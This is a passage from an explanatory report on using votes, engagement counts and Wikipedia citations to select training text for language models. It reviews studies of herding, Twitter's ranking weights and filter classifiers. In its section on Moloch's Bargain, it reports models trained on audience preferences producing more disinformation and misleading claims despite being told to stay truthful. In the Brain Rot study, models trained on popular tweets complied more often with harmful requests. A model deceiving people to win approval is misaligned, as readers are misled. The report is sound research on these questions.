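Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect. Some people responded by voting the comment down too, while others voted it up, apparently to correct a judgment they thought unfair. Taylor writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary on his website, that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Herding on the site therefore mostly raised scores, so an undeservedly high score was more likely to last than an undeservedly low one.

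Taylor reports that the artificial votes raised the proportion of upvotes within particular groups of users, which suggests that some people changed their opinion. The artificial votes also attracted attention, and more people voted, so some of the extra upvotes could have come from people who already liked the comment and noticed it sooner.

The effect also depended on the subject. According to MIT News, the researchers found positive herding under "politics", "culture and society" and "business" but not under "economics", "IT", "fun" or "general news". This is a problem for using votes to choose which writing about contested values a model should learn from, because such writing is most likely to appear under two of the three affected topics. However, the experiment covered comments on only one site, and Duncan Watts, a researcher who was not involved, asked whether the bias towards positive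 votes was specific to that site.

An average increase of 25% would rarely change the result of a threshold filter when most scores are far above or below the threshold. It could matter more for a rule like the one DataComp-LM applied to ELI5, which kept only the highest-scoring answer to each question. If two answers are about equally good, a single early vote may determine which one enters the training set.

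### Does popularity track quality anyway?

Stoddard found that position bias and herding undermine scores as a measure of merit less than he had expected. He defined an article's quality as the score it would receive if the site showed every article to the same number of users and hid scores and other signs of what people thought of it. No site works like this, so he estimated quality from ordinary voting.

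He recorded the position and votes of articles on Hacker News and several Reddit forums every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. The main difficulty is that outsiders cannot see how many people looked at an article without voting. Five votes might mean that five people saw it and loved it, or that 500 saw it and almost all of them shrugged. Stoddard's solution was to estimate how much attention each position brings and then allow for it. The basic model is:

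votes ~ Poisson(exp(p + q))

A Poisson distribution describes how many events occur in a fixed period, given their average rate. Here the events are votes in a ten-minute interval. The term p depends on the article's position during that interval, while q is fixed for each article. Since exp(p + q) equals exp(p) × exp(q), the expected number of votes is an attention factor for the position multiplied by an appeal factor for the article. The model can separate the two factors because articles move up and down the list, so the same article appears in several positions and each position holds many articles over time.

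Suppose the tenth position gets three times as much attention as the fortieth. In ten minutes, an article in tenth place receives 12 votes and one in fortieth place receives 6. Dividing the first article's votes by three to adjust for attention gives 4, so the second article has one and a half times its appeal.

The full model has two more terms, one for articles losing their appeal as they age and one for the influence of the score that voters can see. For Reddit, Stoddard also multiplied the result by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes, because an article can attract many votes without being liked. He tested the method on data from an experimental music site, where some listeners had seen the songs in random order. It predicted those listeners' downloads well but underestimated the totals.

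He then compared estimated quality with the actual score using Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means that the order is identical, and 0 means that there is no consistent relationship. He made the same comparison between quality and the estimated number of views:

| Site or forum | Quality and score | Quality and views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
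| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |

Articles of similar quality often had very different scores. But few mediocre articles became the most popular in their forum, and few excellent ones ended with low scores. Scores therefore look more useful for separating the best articles from the worst than for ranking those in between.

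The two news forums have the weakest correlations between quality and score. This is a concern for WebText-style corpora, which Gururangan and colleagues found to consist largely of news. The r/news figure is also less reliable than most of the others. When Stoddard included the term for visible scores, the model estimated that positions 200 to 300 in r/news got more views than the top 50, so he dropped the term for that forum and for r/pics. His quality estimates for r/news and r/pics therefore do not correct for herding.

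The comparison is also partly circular, because the same votes produce both the score and the quality estimate. If an article gets a lucky burst of votes that its position does not explain, both numbers rise. This could make the correlations look stronger than if Stoddard had been able to measure quality independently, for example by showing the articles to new readers in random order.

In this research, an article's "quality" is the vote it would win from that forum's users under equal exposure. It doesn't directly measure whether the article is true, well argued or morally decent. In the earlier example of the cycling forum, essays in favour of the charge far outscored those against it, even though exposure was equal. By Stoddard's definition the essays in favour are of higher quality, even if the best-reasoned essay on the forum is against the charge. Correcting for position and herding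 makes a score a more accurate measure of what the forum's members like, but it doesn't remove the effect of their preferences.

The correction also does not separate an article from its headline. Stoddard cites Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), who found that the wording of a title strongly affects a Reddit post's popularity. If most voters judge a post without opening it, the model's estimate of an article's quality will include the appeal of its title.

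### Good posts that nobody saw

All these results apply only to articles that received a reasonable amount of attention. During the two weeks of Stoddard's study, people submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News, but only 1,500 reached the main ranking. The median Reddit article in his data had 38 votes, and he had too few observations of most ignored articles to estimate their quality. He also cites an estimate that more than half of the links on Reddit receive at most one upvote.

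A low score can mean that readers disliked a text or that hardly anyone saw it, and a threshold filter discards both kinds of text. This is a serious loss for a developer looking for exemplary writing, because the discarded pages include writing that nobody has assessed as well as bad writing.

Some of the ignored material is good by the crowd's own standard. Stoddard reports that Gilbert's *Widespread Underprovision on Reddit* (2013) showed that more than half of the images that became popular on Reddit were reposts. Users had ignored the same images when they were submitted earlier, often more than once. Since the images had not changed, the difference in votes must have come from the title, the timing, the forum or chance.

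Reposting gives overlooked material another chance, and Stoddard found that videos widely viewed on YouTube were submitted to Reddit more often. He collected 61,110 YouTube videos from 2012 that people had submitted to the r/videos forum a total of 91,841 times. Videos with over a million YouTube views averaged 3.6 submissions each, compared with 1.5 for all videos. Among the videos with over a million views that reached the top 10% of Reddit posts by score, 59% did so on their first submission and the rest needed at least one more.

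Reposts therefore seem to help Reddit find material that is already popular elsewhere. YouTube views are only a proxy for quality, as Stoddard acknowledges, and they have their own rich-get-richer effects. Reposts could have favored popular material in WebText too, since a page needed only one link with at least 3 points to qualify. If a famous magazine publishes an essay, several people will probably post it, and one of the posts may reach 3 points. An equally good essay on an unknown writer's blog may be submitted only once, at a quiet hour, and never reach that score. This may partly explain why a few professional publishers supply so much of OpenWebText, although nobody has tested it.

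### What voters prefer

Even if every text got equal exposure, votes would still depend on voters' preferences. A developer might want to know what those preferences are, but they are hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, assembled 317 million human judgments of 2.8 million texts, including 5.7 million votes on stories and 76 million on jokes, both from Reddit. They tried two ways of predicting which texts people would prefer. In the first, language models applied written criteria that the team's software had discovered from examples. In the second, the team trained a model directly on the texts and judgments, without requiring it to state criteria.

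The directly trained models predicted better, which suggests that people's choices follow patterns the written criteria don't capture. The gap was largest for community votes and smallest for selections by expert editors and judges. The "community votes" include citations and Twitter reactions as well as Reddit karma, so the result covers more than upvotes. It does suggest that a crowd's choices will be harder to explain than an editor's.

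In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied comments in Reddit discussions where people ask for advice or support on subjects such as health, money and relationships. Within the same discussion, formal comments tended to have higher scores. Comments with what they call an experiential voice, meaning more first-person pronouns, past-tense verbs and words about feeling or perception, tended to have lower scores, as did comments expressing more positive emotion. More toxic comments and those expressing more negative emotion had higher scores, but these two associations were very small.

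The comparison is observational, so formal comments may score well because they contain more useful information rather than because of their style. A developer who selects advice by karma should still expect to lose some personal testimony, which may be among the best examples of one person helping another. The quality filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt also gave lower scores to first-person writing, so a developer who used both methods might penalize it twice.

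Goyal and colleagues set out mainly to audit Reddit Answers, an AI search feature that responds to a question by finding comments across the site and combining them into a single reply. The audit therefore concerns retrieval rather than training, but it shows what can happen when a language model's output depends on text that a crowd has already ranked.

The team wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 forums, submitted each one to Reddit Answers three times, and compared the comments it used with others from the same discussions. A comment's score was the strongest predictor of selection they found. An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's score percentile within its discussion multiplied the odds of selection by 2.88, which would raise a 10% chance to about 24%. The typical selected comment had a higher score than 91% of the discussion, while the typical unselected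 comment was near the middle. Selected comments had also appeared sooner, at a median of 1.2 hours after the original post compared with 5.9 hours for the rest.

Experiential voice had the opposite effect. An increase of one standard deviation multiplied a comment's odds of selection by 0.79, which would lower a 10% chance to about 8%. After the team adjusted for the comment's score, position and age, the figure was still 0.86, so votes explained only part of the bias against personal testimony. Reddit Answers removed more of it when writing its answers, in which first-person singular pronouns made up 0.06% of the words, compared with 3.3% in the comments it quoted.

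Reddit Answers seldom selected unpopular comments either. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all the comments the team collected but only 0.53% of those Reddit Answers selected. A developer who applied WebText's threshold of 3 would exclude all comments with a score of zero or below.

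## What kind of text does engagement reward?

A developer who selects text by engagement on most social media learns which posts made people react, but not whether they approved. An angry reply adds as much to the reply count as a grateful one, and people share some posts only to mock them. Reddit is an exception, because a post's score falls when readers vote it down.

### Who sets the weights

A platform that ranks posts by engagement has to combine several kinds of reaction into one score. Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published much of its ranking code earlier that year, and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* discusses the formula. For each viewer and each post, a model predicts the probability of several actions. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

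score = w(like) × P(like) + w(retweet) × P(retweet) + w(reply) × P(reply) + …

The model learns the probabilities from users' behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, the weights first reported in 2023 made a like worth half a retweet and a reply worth 27 retweets. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights, with 13.5 for a reply. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an undated post about a later version of X's code, gives 5. Outside programmers found a different set in the 2023 code, which Social Media Today reported as 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply. Twitter ranked posts in stages, and pashanomics' *Twitter Algorithm Review* notes that a like seemed to carry different weights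 at different stages.

Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. The first, a tribute to a retiring nurse, gets 100 likes and 5 replies. The second, which claims that nurses are overpaid, gets 20 likes and 40 mostly angry replies. If the model predicts these rates correctly and nobody reacts in any other way, the scores added up over all 1,000 viewers are as follows:

| Weights | Like | Reply | Liked post | Disputed post |
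|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, first reported in 2023 | 0.5 | 27 | 185 | 1,090 |
| Twitter, revised in 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 117.5 | 550 |
| X, later version | 0.5 | 5 | 75 | 210 |
| Other set in the 2023 code | 30 | 1 | 3,005 | 640 |
| All reactions equal | 1 | 1 | 105 | 60 |

The disputed post wins under the first three sets and loses under the other two, although readers behaved identically under all five. JOPR explains that the later code gives rare actions larger weights because their low probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score. A large weight on replies therefore need not mean that the company wanted arguments, but it still favours posts that provoke replies.

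A developer collecting training text would probably see only the public counts and might add them up, giving every reaction a weight of 1. The platform's weights would still affect the result, because they help decide how many people see each post. If the platform shows the disputed post to 5,000 people and the tribute to 1,000, and the reaction rates stay the same, the disputed post gets 300 reactions and the tribute 105. A filter with a threshold of 200 reactions would keep only the disputed post. Counting only likes would not fix this, since each post would have 100.

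### Moral language and anger

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 social media messages about three polarising issues. They counted moral-emotional words, which express both a moral judgment and a feeling, such as "shameful". Each additional moral-emotional word in a message was associated with a 20% increase in sharing. They also found that this language spread more strongly among liberals and among conservatives than between the two groups.

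These findings are correlations, and attempts to replicate them have produced mixed results. In a follow-up on political messages from 2016, reported by PsyPost, Brady found a stronger effect for conservatives than for liberals. If that holds more widely, a filter based on share counts would give one side's moral language a larger advantage than the other's, even if both sides wrote equally well.

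Correlations like these also don't show why emotional posts spread. Users might follow people who write that way. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter to separate the effect of its ranking from users' choices of whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

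Users then rated the tweets from both lists in a random order. The team did not assign people to different feeds, so the audit compares two selections of tweets for the same person. Users judged the emotions in each tweet, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the differences between the engagement list and the chronological list in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied:

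| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Tweets on the engagement list were also more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24), and readers felt worse about that side after reading them (−0.17). Readers also reported slightly more happiness (0.12), so the ranking didn't select only unpleasant material. For political tweets, though, the algorithm chose ones that people were more likely to react to but less likely to say they wanted.

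This matters for a corpus of exemplary writing because much of the writing about contested values is political. If a developer selected the political posts with the most engagement, the model could learn from angrier writing than the same readers would have picked. The audit doesn't show this directly, because Milli and colleagues studied a personalised ranking, not the posts with the highest total engagement.

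The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%). But the results were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets. The team cites a separate 2023 audit by Bouchaud and colleagues, which likewise found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed.

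A large experiment on Facebook and Instagram found that their ranking algorithms had no significant effect on how users felt about political opponents over periods of up to three months. This doesn't show that the algorithms selected calmer posts, and for a training corpus, the posts matter more than any lasting effect on their readers.

### Training a model on popular tweets

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, tested what happens when a language model learns from high-engagement text. They started with a million public tweets from 2021 to 2023 and defined "junk" in two ways. The first definition depended only on engagement and length. A tweet was junk if it had more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total and was shorter than 30 tokens. The comparison set contained tweets longer than 100 tokens with no engagement.

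The second definition was based on content. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, labelled each tweet as junk or high quality. Its instructions defined conspiracy theories, clickbait and spam as junk, and well-sourced, thoughtful or educational tweets as high quality. Its labels matched human judges' labels 76% of the time.

The team further trained four existing models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on 1.22 million tokens of one kind of tweet. They then briefly instruction-tuned each model, which teaches it to respond to requests. For Llama 3 8B, they also tested tweets chosen by popularity regardless of length, a random sample of tweets, and ordinary web text from C4. The reasoning test consists of science questions that the model works through step by step, and the long-text test requires finding information in long passages. Risk measures compliance with harmful requests,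 so lower is better.

| Text used for further training | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Popular and short tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Ignored and long tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Popular tweets of any length | 54.1 | 70.2 | 71.2 |
| Ignored tweets of any length | 70.7 | 83.9 | 64.8 |
| Tweets labelled junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
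| Tweets labelled high quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

When Xing and colleagues selected tweets by popularity alone, popular tweets lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points compared with ignored ones, while the difference between tweets labelled junk and high quality was 8.9 points. Short tweets and obviously bad content therefore do not fully explain the damage to reasoning. Popularity alone raised the risk score by only 6.4 points, but when tweets were selected by length alone, short ones raised it by 28.6 points compared with long ones. Most of the increase in risk under the first definition therefore seems to come from brevity.

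Random tweets are a better comparison than ignored ones for a developer deciding whether to use a popularity threshold, because the alternative would usually be a sample of everything. Compared with training on random tweets, training on popular tweets of any length lowered reasoning by 12.7 points and long-text performance by 6.2, but also lowered risk by 11.9. These figures come from separate experiments on a single model, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that selecting for popularity hurt reasoning, and gives no sign that it made the model less safe than random tweets would have.

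The models trained on popular, short tweets often gave an answer without working through the problem. About 75% of their wrong answers on the reasoning test contained no reasoning, compared with 30% for a model trained on tweets selected only for being short. More instruction tuning helped, but after ten times as many examples the model was still 17.3 points below the original on reasoning.

The paper's claim that popular tweets increase "dark traits" such as psychopathy needs more caution. On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 before the extra training, 39.7 after ignored tweets and 75.7 after popular, short ones. But a model trained on an equal mixture of the two scored 29.4, lower than the model trained on ignored tweets alone. The score of Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size, barely changed (0.3 after ignored tweets and 1.1 after popular ones), so the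 increase in Llama's score was not a general effect of engagement.

Popular, short tweets contained more anger and negative sentiment than long, ignored ones, according to automatic classifiers. Xing and colleagues treat this as a possible cause of the personality changes but do not claim to have shown it.

Apart from the C4 comparison, the team used only tweets in this further training, and they warn against applying the results to other platforms or kinds of text. A filter that selected popular essays could have quite different effects. A developer building a pretraining corpus would also mix popular posts with a lot of other text. When the mixture was 20% popular, short tweets and 80% ignored, long ones, Llama scored almost the same on all three tests as it did with no popular tweets, but the smallest model lost about 5 points on long texts.

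The effect of model size is also unclear. Llama 3 70B dropped from 57.8 to 52.7 on the harder science questions after training on popular, short tweets. But the team compared it only with the original model, so further training on tweets of any kind could have caused some of the loss.

### Training a model on what an audience prefers

A developer might try to avoid these problems by asking people which of two texts they prefer instead of counting reactions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a version of this with a simulated audience. They had two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. The training worked as follows:

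1. The model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, and each one chose a message.
3. The team discarded the less popular message and trained the model to write more like the winner.

After this training, the models usually won more often against their original versions. Qwen's social media posts, for example, won about 55% of the time. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for several problems, with these results:

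| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% | 30.0% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.0% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
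| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The paper's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in social media disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% with a second training method, in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Llama's rate fell with the same method. Some of the relative increases are also based on very few messages. For example, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15.

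The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by facts such as age, education and income instead of biographies. With the basic training method, populist language and misleading sales claims still increased for both models, but disinformation in social media posts and encouragement of unsafe behaviour decreased for both.

The increase in populism is perhaps the most robust finding and also the most open to dispute. The paper counts populism as a harm because it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides society into opposing camps. A reader who thinks some institutions deserve less trust might disagree. Calling the increase a harm requires a judgment about political values, which the audience's choices can't settle.

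El and Zou checked whether real people shared the simulated audience's preferences, but only for sales. People chose a trained Llama model's pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Real readers may be harder to impress in the other two settings. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so an invented death toll could make a news post more gripping without counting against it, while a reader who had seen the news might reject the post. El and Zou also didn't train a model on losing or randomly chosen messages, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the audience's choices and how much from training a model on its own writing.

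The texts came from language models, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about selecting among texts that people wrote. But it shows a risk that applies to human writing too. If readers cannot check a claim, a writer who exaggerates may win their approval, and a filter based on their choices will keep the exaggeration.

### What a developer could do about it

Developers can learn from engagement what people pay attention to. A model trained without the arguments that provoke people would probably represent public life poorly, and a curator with quiet tastes might leave those arguments out. In Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one, and participants in the audit liked the engagement-based feed's tweets slightly more overall. This is a good reason to include some high-engagement text in a broad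 corpus, but a weaker reason to treat it as an example of how to write or reason, because people also pay attention to things they wish they had not seen.

Developers could also change the weights. In the later version of X's code, the weight for reporting a post is −234. Suppose the model predicts a 0.1% chance that each viewer will report the post about nurses' pay. Over 1,000 viewers, this subtracts 234 from the post's score of 210, leaving −24, so the tribute ranks higher with 75. But a developer outside the company would rarely have the data to do this, because platforms don't usually publish how many people reported a post.

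Another option is to ask readers what they want. Milli and colleagues re-ranked roughly 20 tweets per participant by whether that person had said they wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement list, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A corpus built this way from a politically one-sided group of readers could be more pleasant for them and even more one-sided.

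The team got a better result when they broke ties between tweets a reader liked equally by favoring those that expressed no hostility towards a political group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. The team had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so the method might work differently with a larger pool.

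A developer could instead keep only texts that are popular and also pass a check on their content. Each requirement would exclude texts that the other lets through, since Xing and colleagues found that popularity was only weakly related to GPT-4o-mini's quality labels. They did not train a model on tweets that were both popular and high quality, which would be the most useful test of this approach. The check would also need written criteria. Under theirs, any superficial lifestyle post that shows off personal success, exotic holidays or a perfect relationship was junk. Many people would agree with that rule, but it is a curator's judgment about what is worth reading, and it would exclude such posts even when they were popular.

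## What does a link from Wikipedia or a citation count certify?

People who like or share a post rarely have to defend their choice, but Wikipedia's volunteer editors sometimes do. An editor usually links to an outside page because it supports a particular sentence in an article, and any other editor can remove the link if they think the page is a poor source. Some developers collect the linked pages themselves, while others train a quality classifier to recognise similar pages elsewhere on the web.

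### Collecting the pages that Wikipedia cites

Barham, May and Van Durme (2025), in *MegaWika 2*, extracted 237 million citations from 77 million Wikipedia articles in 50 languages. Of these, 172 million pointed to a web page, and the rest to books and other sources without a web address. They tried to download each page and extract its text, dropping any result shorter than 100 words, and obtained text for 63 million of the web citations.

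Many citations point to the same page, so there were only 87 million different web addresses, and the team could retrieve text from only about a quarter of them. The other pages had disappeared, had moved, or were behind a paywall or CAPTCHA. A corpus built this way therefore contains little text from books or subscription-only journals, even where editors relied on them heavily.

Only 1.4 million (1.6%) of the 87 million addresses also appear in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus that a classifier selected for educational value. The true overlap is probably somewhat higher, because the team counted slightly different addresses for the same page as different pages. FineWeb-Edu also can't include cited pages that are missing from Common Crawl, its source. Even so, the small overlap suggests that Wikipedia's editors and the classifier choose very different material.

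### The LLaMA classifier

The best-known use of Wikipedia's links is in LLaMA, the first of Meta's Llama series of language models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe the following steps for English text from Common Crawl:

1. They took five snapshots of the crawl from 2017 to 2020, then removed duplicate lines and pages in other languages.
2. They used a small language model to filter out low-quality pages.
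3. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites from randomly sampled pages.
4. They discarded every page that the classifier did not label as a reference.

Pages that passed the classifier made up 67% of LLaMA's training mix. Another 15% came from C4, which did not go through the classifier, and 4.5% came from Wikipedia itself. LLaMA's classifier used the sources of Wikipedia articles as examples of good text, whereas GPT-3's filter had used the articles themselves.

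Touvron and colleagues describe the classifier in one sentence and give neither a reason for choosing it nor its threshold. Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) had to fill these gaps when they rebuilt the dataset in *RedPajama*. They extracted 38 million web addresses from English Wikipedia, downloaded 300,000 of the pages, and trained a fastText classifier that scores pages only by which words they contain. They dropped pages that scored below 0.25 because this left about as much text as LLaMA had used, so the amount of text determined how strict the filter was, as it had with *The Pile*.

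Weber and colleagues also report that the small language model in step 2 was trained on Wikipedia articles and ranked pages by how well it predicted their words. A page therefore had to resemble Wikipedia's prose before the classifier checked whether it resembled Wikipedia's sources.

The classifier retains little of the editors' judgment because its negative examples were random web pages, not sources that editors had rejected. GPT-3's classifier retained little of the Reddit voters' judgment for the same reason. An editor might replace a tabloid's report of a trial with a newspaper's because the newspaper has a better record of correcting its mistakes, but that record does not appear in the text of either report.

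*AboutMe*, the study of how filters treat different web authors, included a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia links to. The study asked which pages would survive if a developer kept only the top 10% of scores, and which would go if the developer removed the bottom 10%. A filter with no preferences would give a figure of about 10% in every case:

| | Most often kept | Most often removed |
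|---|---|---|
| Topic of the site | News and media (28%), clubs (23%), music (23%) | Blogs (21%), furniture and jewellery (20%), homes (19%) |
| Author's occupation | Correspondent (32%), mayor (30%), historian (30%) | Quilter (25%), home inspector (24%), crafter (24%) |

A classifier trained on Wikipedia's own articles favoured different topics, led by research, film and music, and news was not among its top five. *AboutMe* also found that every filter except the classifier of cited pages removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages on the same topic. That exception would fit Wikipedia's preference for established publishers over people who publish their own work, although the study did not test that explanation. A developer who wants examples of good conduct may find a quilter's blog as useful as a mayor's website.

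### Whether later corpora kept the classifier

Weber and colleagues reproduced the classifier for the first RedPajama dataset, and its effects carried over to SlimPajama, a cleaned version of that dataset. Their second dataset includes 46 measurements for each document, one of which scores its resemblance to Wikipedia's references, and developers can choose which to use.

The team compared filters by training models of 468 million parameters on differently filtered text. Two recipes for the second dataset used the classifier of cited pages, and the resulting models averaged 35.8% and 35.9% on a set of benchmarks. Models trained on six other recipes for the same nine crawls averaged between 35.3% and 36.7%. The recipes differ in several other ways, so these results don't isolate the classifier's effect, but they give a developer little reason to prefer the classifier.

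Meta returned to the idea in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which mentions experiments with a classifier that predicts whether Wikipedia would reference a text. The paper presents the classifier as one of several filters and does not report how much of the final corpus depended on it.

Recent open corpora mostly use other reference sets. *DataComp-LM* tested Wikipedia articles as examples, after removing the headings "See Also" and "References" so the classifier could not rely on them. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines the classifier based on Reddit explanations and synthetic instructions with one trained on synthetic text and a language model's ratings. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles to its positive examples. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores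 pages with ten existing classifiers, none of which is trained to recognize cited pages.

### How a reference gets into an article

Wikipedia's editors choose sources under written rules. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) describes three core policies. Articles must represent the significant published views on a topic fairly and in proportion, readers must be able to check that information comes from a reliable source (the verifiability policy), and editors must not add original research. A separate guideline sets out which sources count as reliable, and it favours independent publishers with a reputation for checking facts.

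A disputed reference typically goes through several stages:

1. An editor adds a claim and cites a page in support.
2. Another editor who objects can reverse the change.
3. The two argue on the article's discussion page, where others can join in.
4. If the dispute concerns the publisher in general, someone can take it to a noticeboard for questions about sources.
5. An experienced editor may close the discussion by summarising what the participants agreed, giving weight to their arguments as well as their numbers.

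Editors record the results of these debates in a list of frequently discussed sources. They rate some publishers as generally reliable and others as generally unreliable, and note where they could not agree or where reliability depends on the subject. They may discourage almost all use of the lowest-rated publishers or block links to them.

These rules can produce a very different result from votes. The *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, was the ninth-largest source in OpenWebText, with about 58,000 documents that had passed the karma threshold. Wikipedia's editors agreed in 2017 to stop using it as a source in most circumstances. Reddit users were voting on whether a link deserved attention, while Wikipedia's editors had to decide whether they could trust the publisher's facts. The editors also recorded their reasons publicly, which Reddit voters don't have to do.

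Most individual links get much less scrutiny than this. Yang and Colavizza note that Wikipedia has few active editors for its size, that many articles contain unsupported or outdated claims, and that readers make little use of the references. A downloaded list of links doesn't show whether several careful editors checked and kept a ten-year-old link or nobody has opened it since it was added.

### Who edits, and what they cite

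Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but relatively few people write most of it. Gururangan and colleagues summarise research showing that editors are disproportionately men and less likely to come from rural areas. They also describe an Anglo-American perspective in the English edition. Seven of the ten people it mentions most often are US presidents, and the only woman is Queen Victoria.

English is also over-represented among the links. The figures from Barham and colleagues imply that English articles make up 13% of their collection but contain a third of its web citations. This works out to about 5.7 web citations per English article, compared with 1.7 per article in the other 49 languages. Even a developer who collects cited pages from every edition will get a corpus shaped largely by the English edition.

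To study the politics of these sources, Yang and Colavizza used a dataset of 29.3 million citations from English Wikipedia in May 2020, of which about 30% were to news media. They gave each outlet a score based on the political views of its Facebook followers:

score = −2 × (share very liberal) − 1 × (share liberal) + 1 × (share conservative) + 2 × (share very conservative)

An outlet's score is the average of its followers' politics, on a scale from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, with moderates at 0. If an outlet's followers are 20% very liberal, 30% liberal, 30% moderate, 15% conservative and 5% very conservative, its score is −0.45. The 4.9 million citations the team could score averaged −0.51, about halfway between moderate and liberal. The liberal lean appeared in all four broad subject areas the team examined, from culture to science.

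The score describes an outlet's audience, so it can't show whether a cited article was partisan. Liberal readers might follow a newspaper for its football coverage. Yang and Colavizza also don't compare the cited outlets with all the outlets that editors could have cited. If most English-language news sites with large free archives have liberal audiences, an editor who chose among them at random would produce a liberal average too.

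One possible explanation is that editors look for accuracy and that the more accurate outlets happen to have liberal audiences. Yang and Colavizza tested this with reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. They compared each group with outlets rated "mostly factual", allowing for the subject of the Wikipedia article:

| Reliability rating | Difference in political score |
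|---|---|
| Very high | +0.16 (more conservative) |
| High | −0.09 (more liberal) |
| Mixed | −0.20 (more liberal) |
| Low | +0.09 (more conservative) |

The researchers conclude that reliability and political leaning have no clear relationship. The difference for low-rated outlets also almost disappeared when they left out YouTube, which the service rates as a single source.

This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the comparison covers only outlets that editors had cited. If editors rejected many unreliable conservative outlets and fewer unreliable liberal ones, the remaining sources would lean liberal because of a judgment about reliability, even if reliability and politics were unrelated among them. Testing this would require examining the rejected sources too. The ratings are also rough, since the service may base its verdict on as few as ten headlines and five stories per outlet.

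Some of the preferences are less contentious. Yang and Colavizza cite a 2008 count in which the BBC, the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were the most cited news outlets on Wikipedia. All three are among the four largest sources in OpenWebText, so replacing Reddit's votes with Wikipedia's links could leave a developer with many of the same publishers.

Teplitskiy, Lu and Duede (2017), in *Amplifying the Impact of Open Access*, found that English Wikipedia was more likely to cite scientific journals that had more academic influence, and also more likely to cite those that anyone can read without paying. An editor cannot easily check a claim against a paywalled article, so a freely available paper has an advantage over an equally good one that isn't free.

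The rules also exclude knowledge that nobody has published. Yang and Colavizza point out that this affects cultures that pass on knowledge orally, and suggest that Wikipedia might need to accept a wider range of sources. An elder's account of how a community settles quarrels could be an excellent example of moral reasoning, but an editor could not cite it until someone published it.

### The dispute over source ratings

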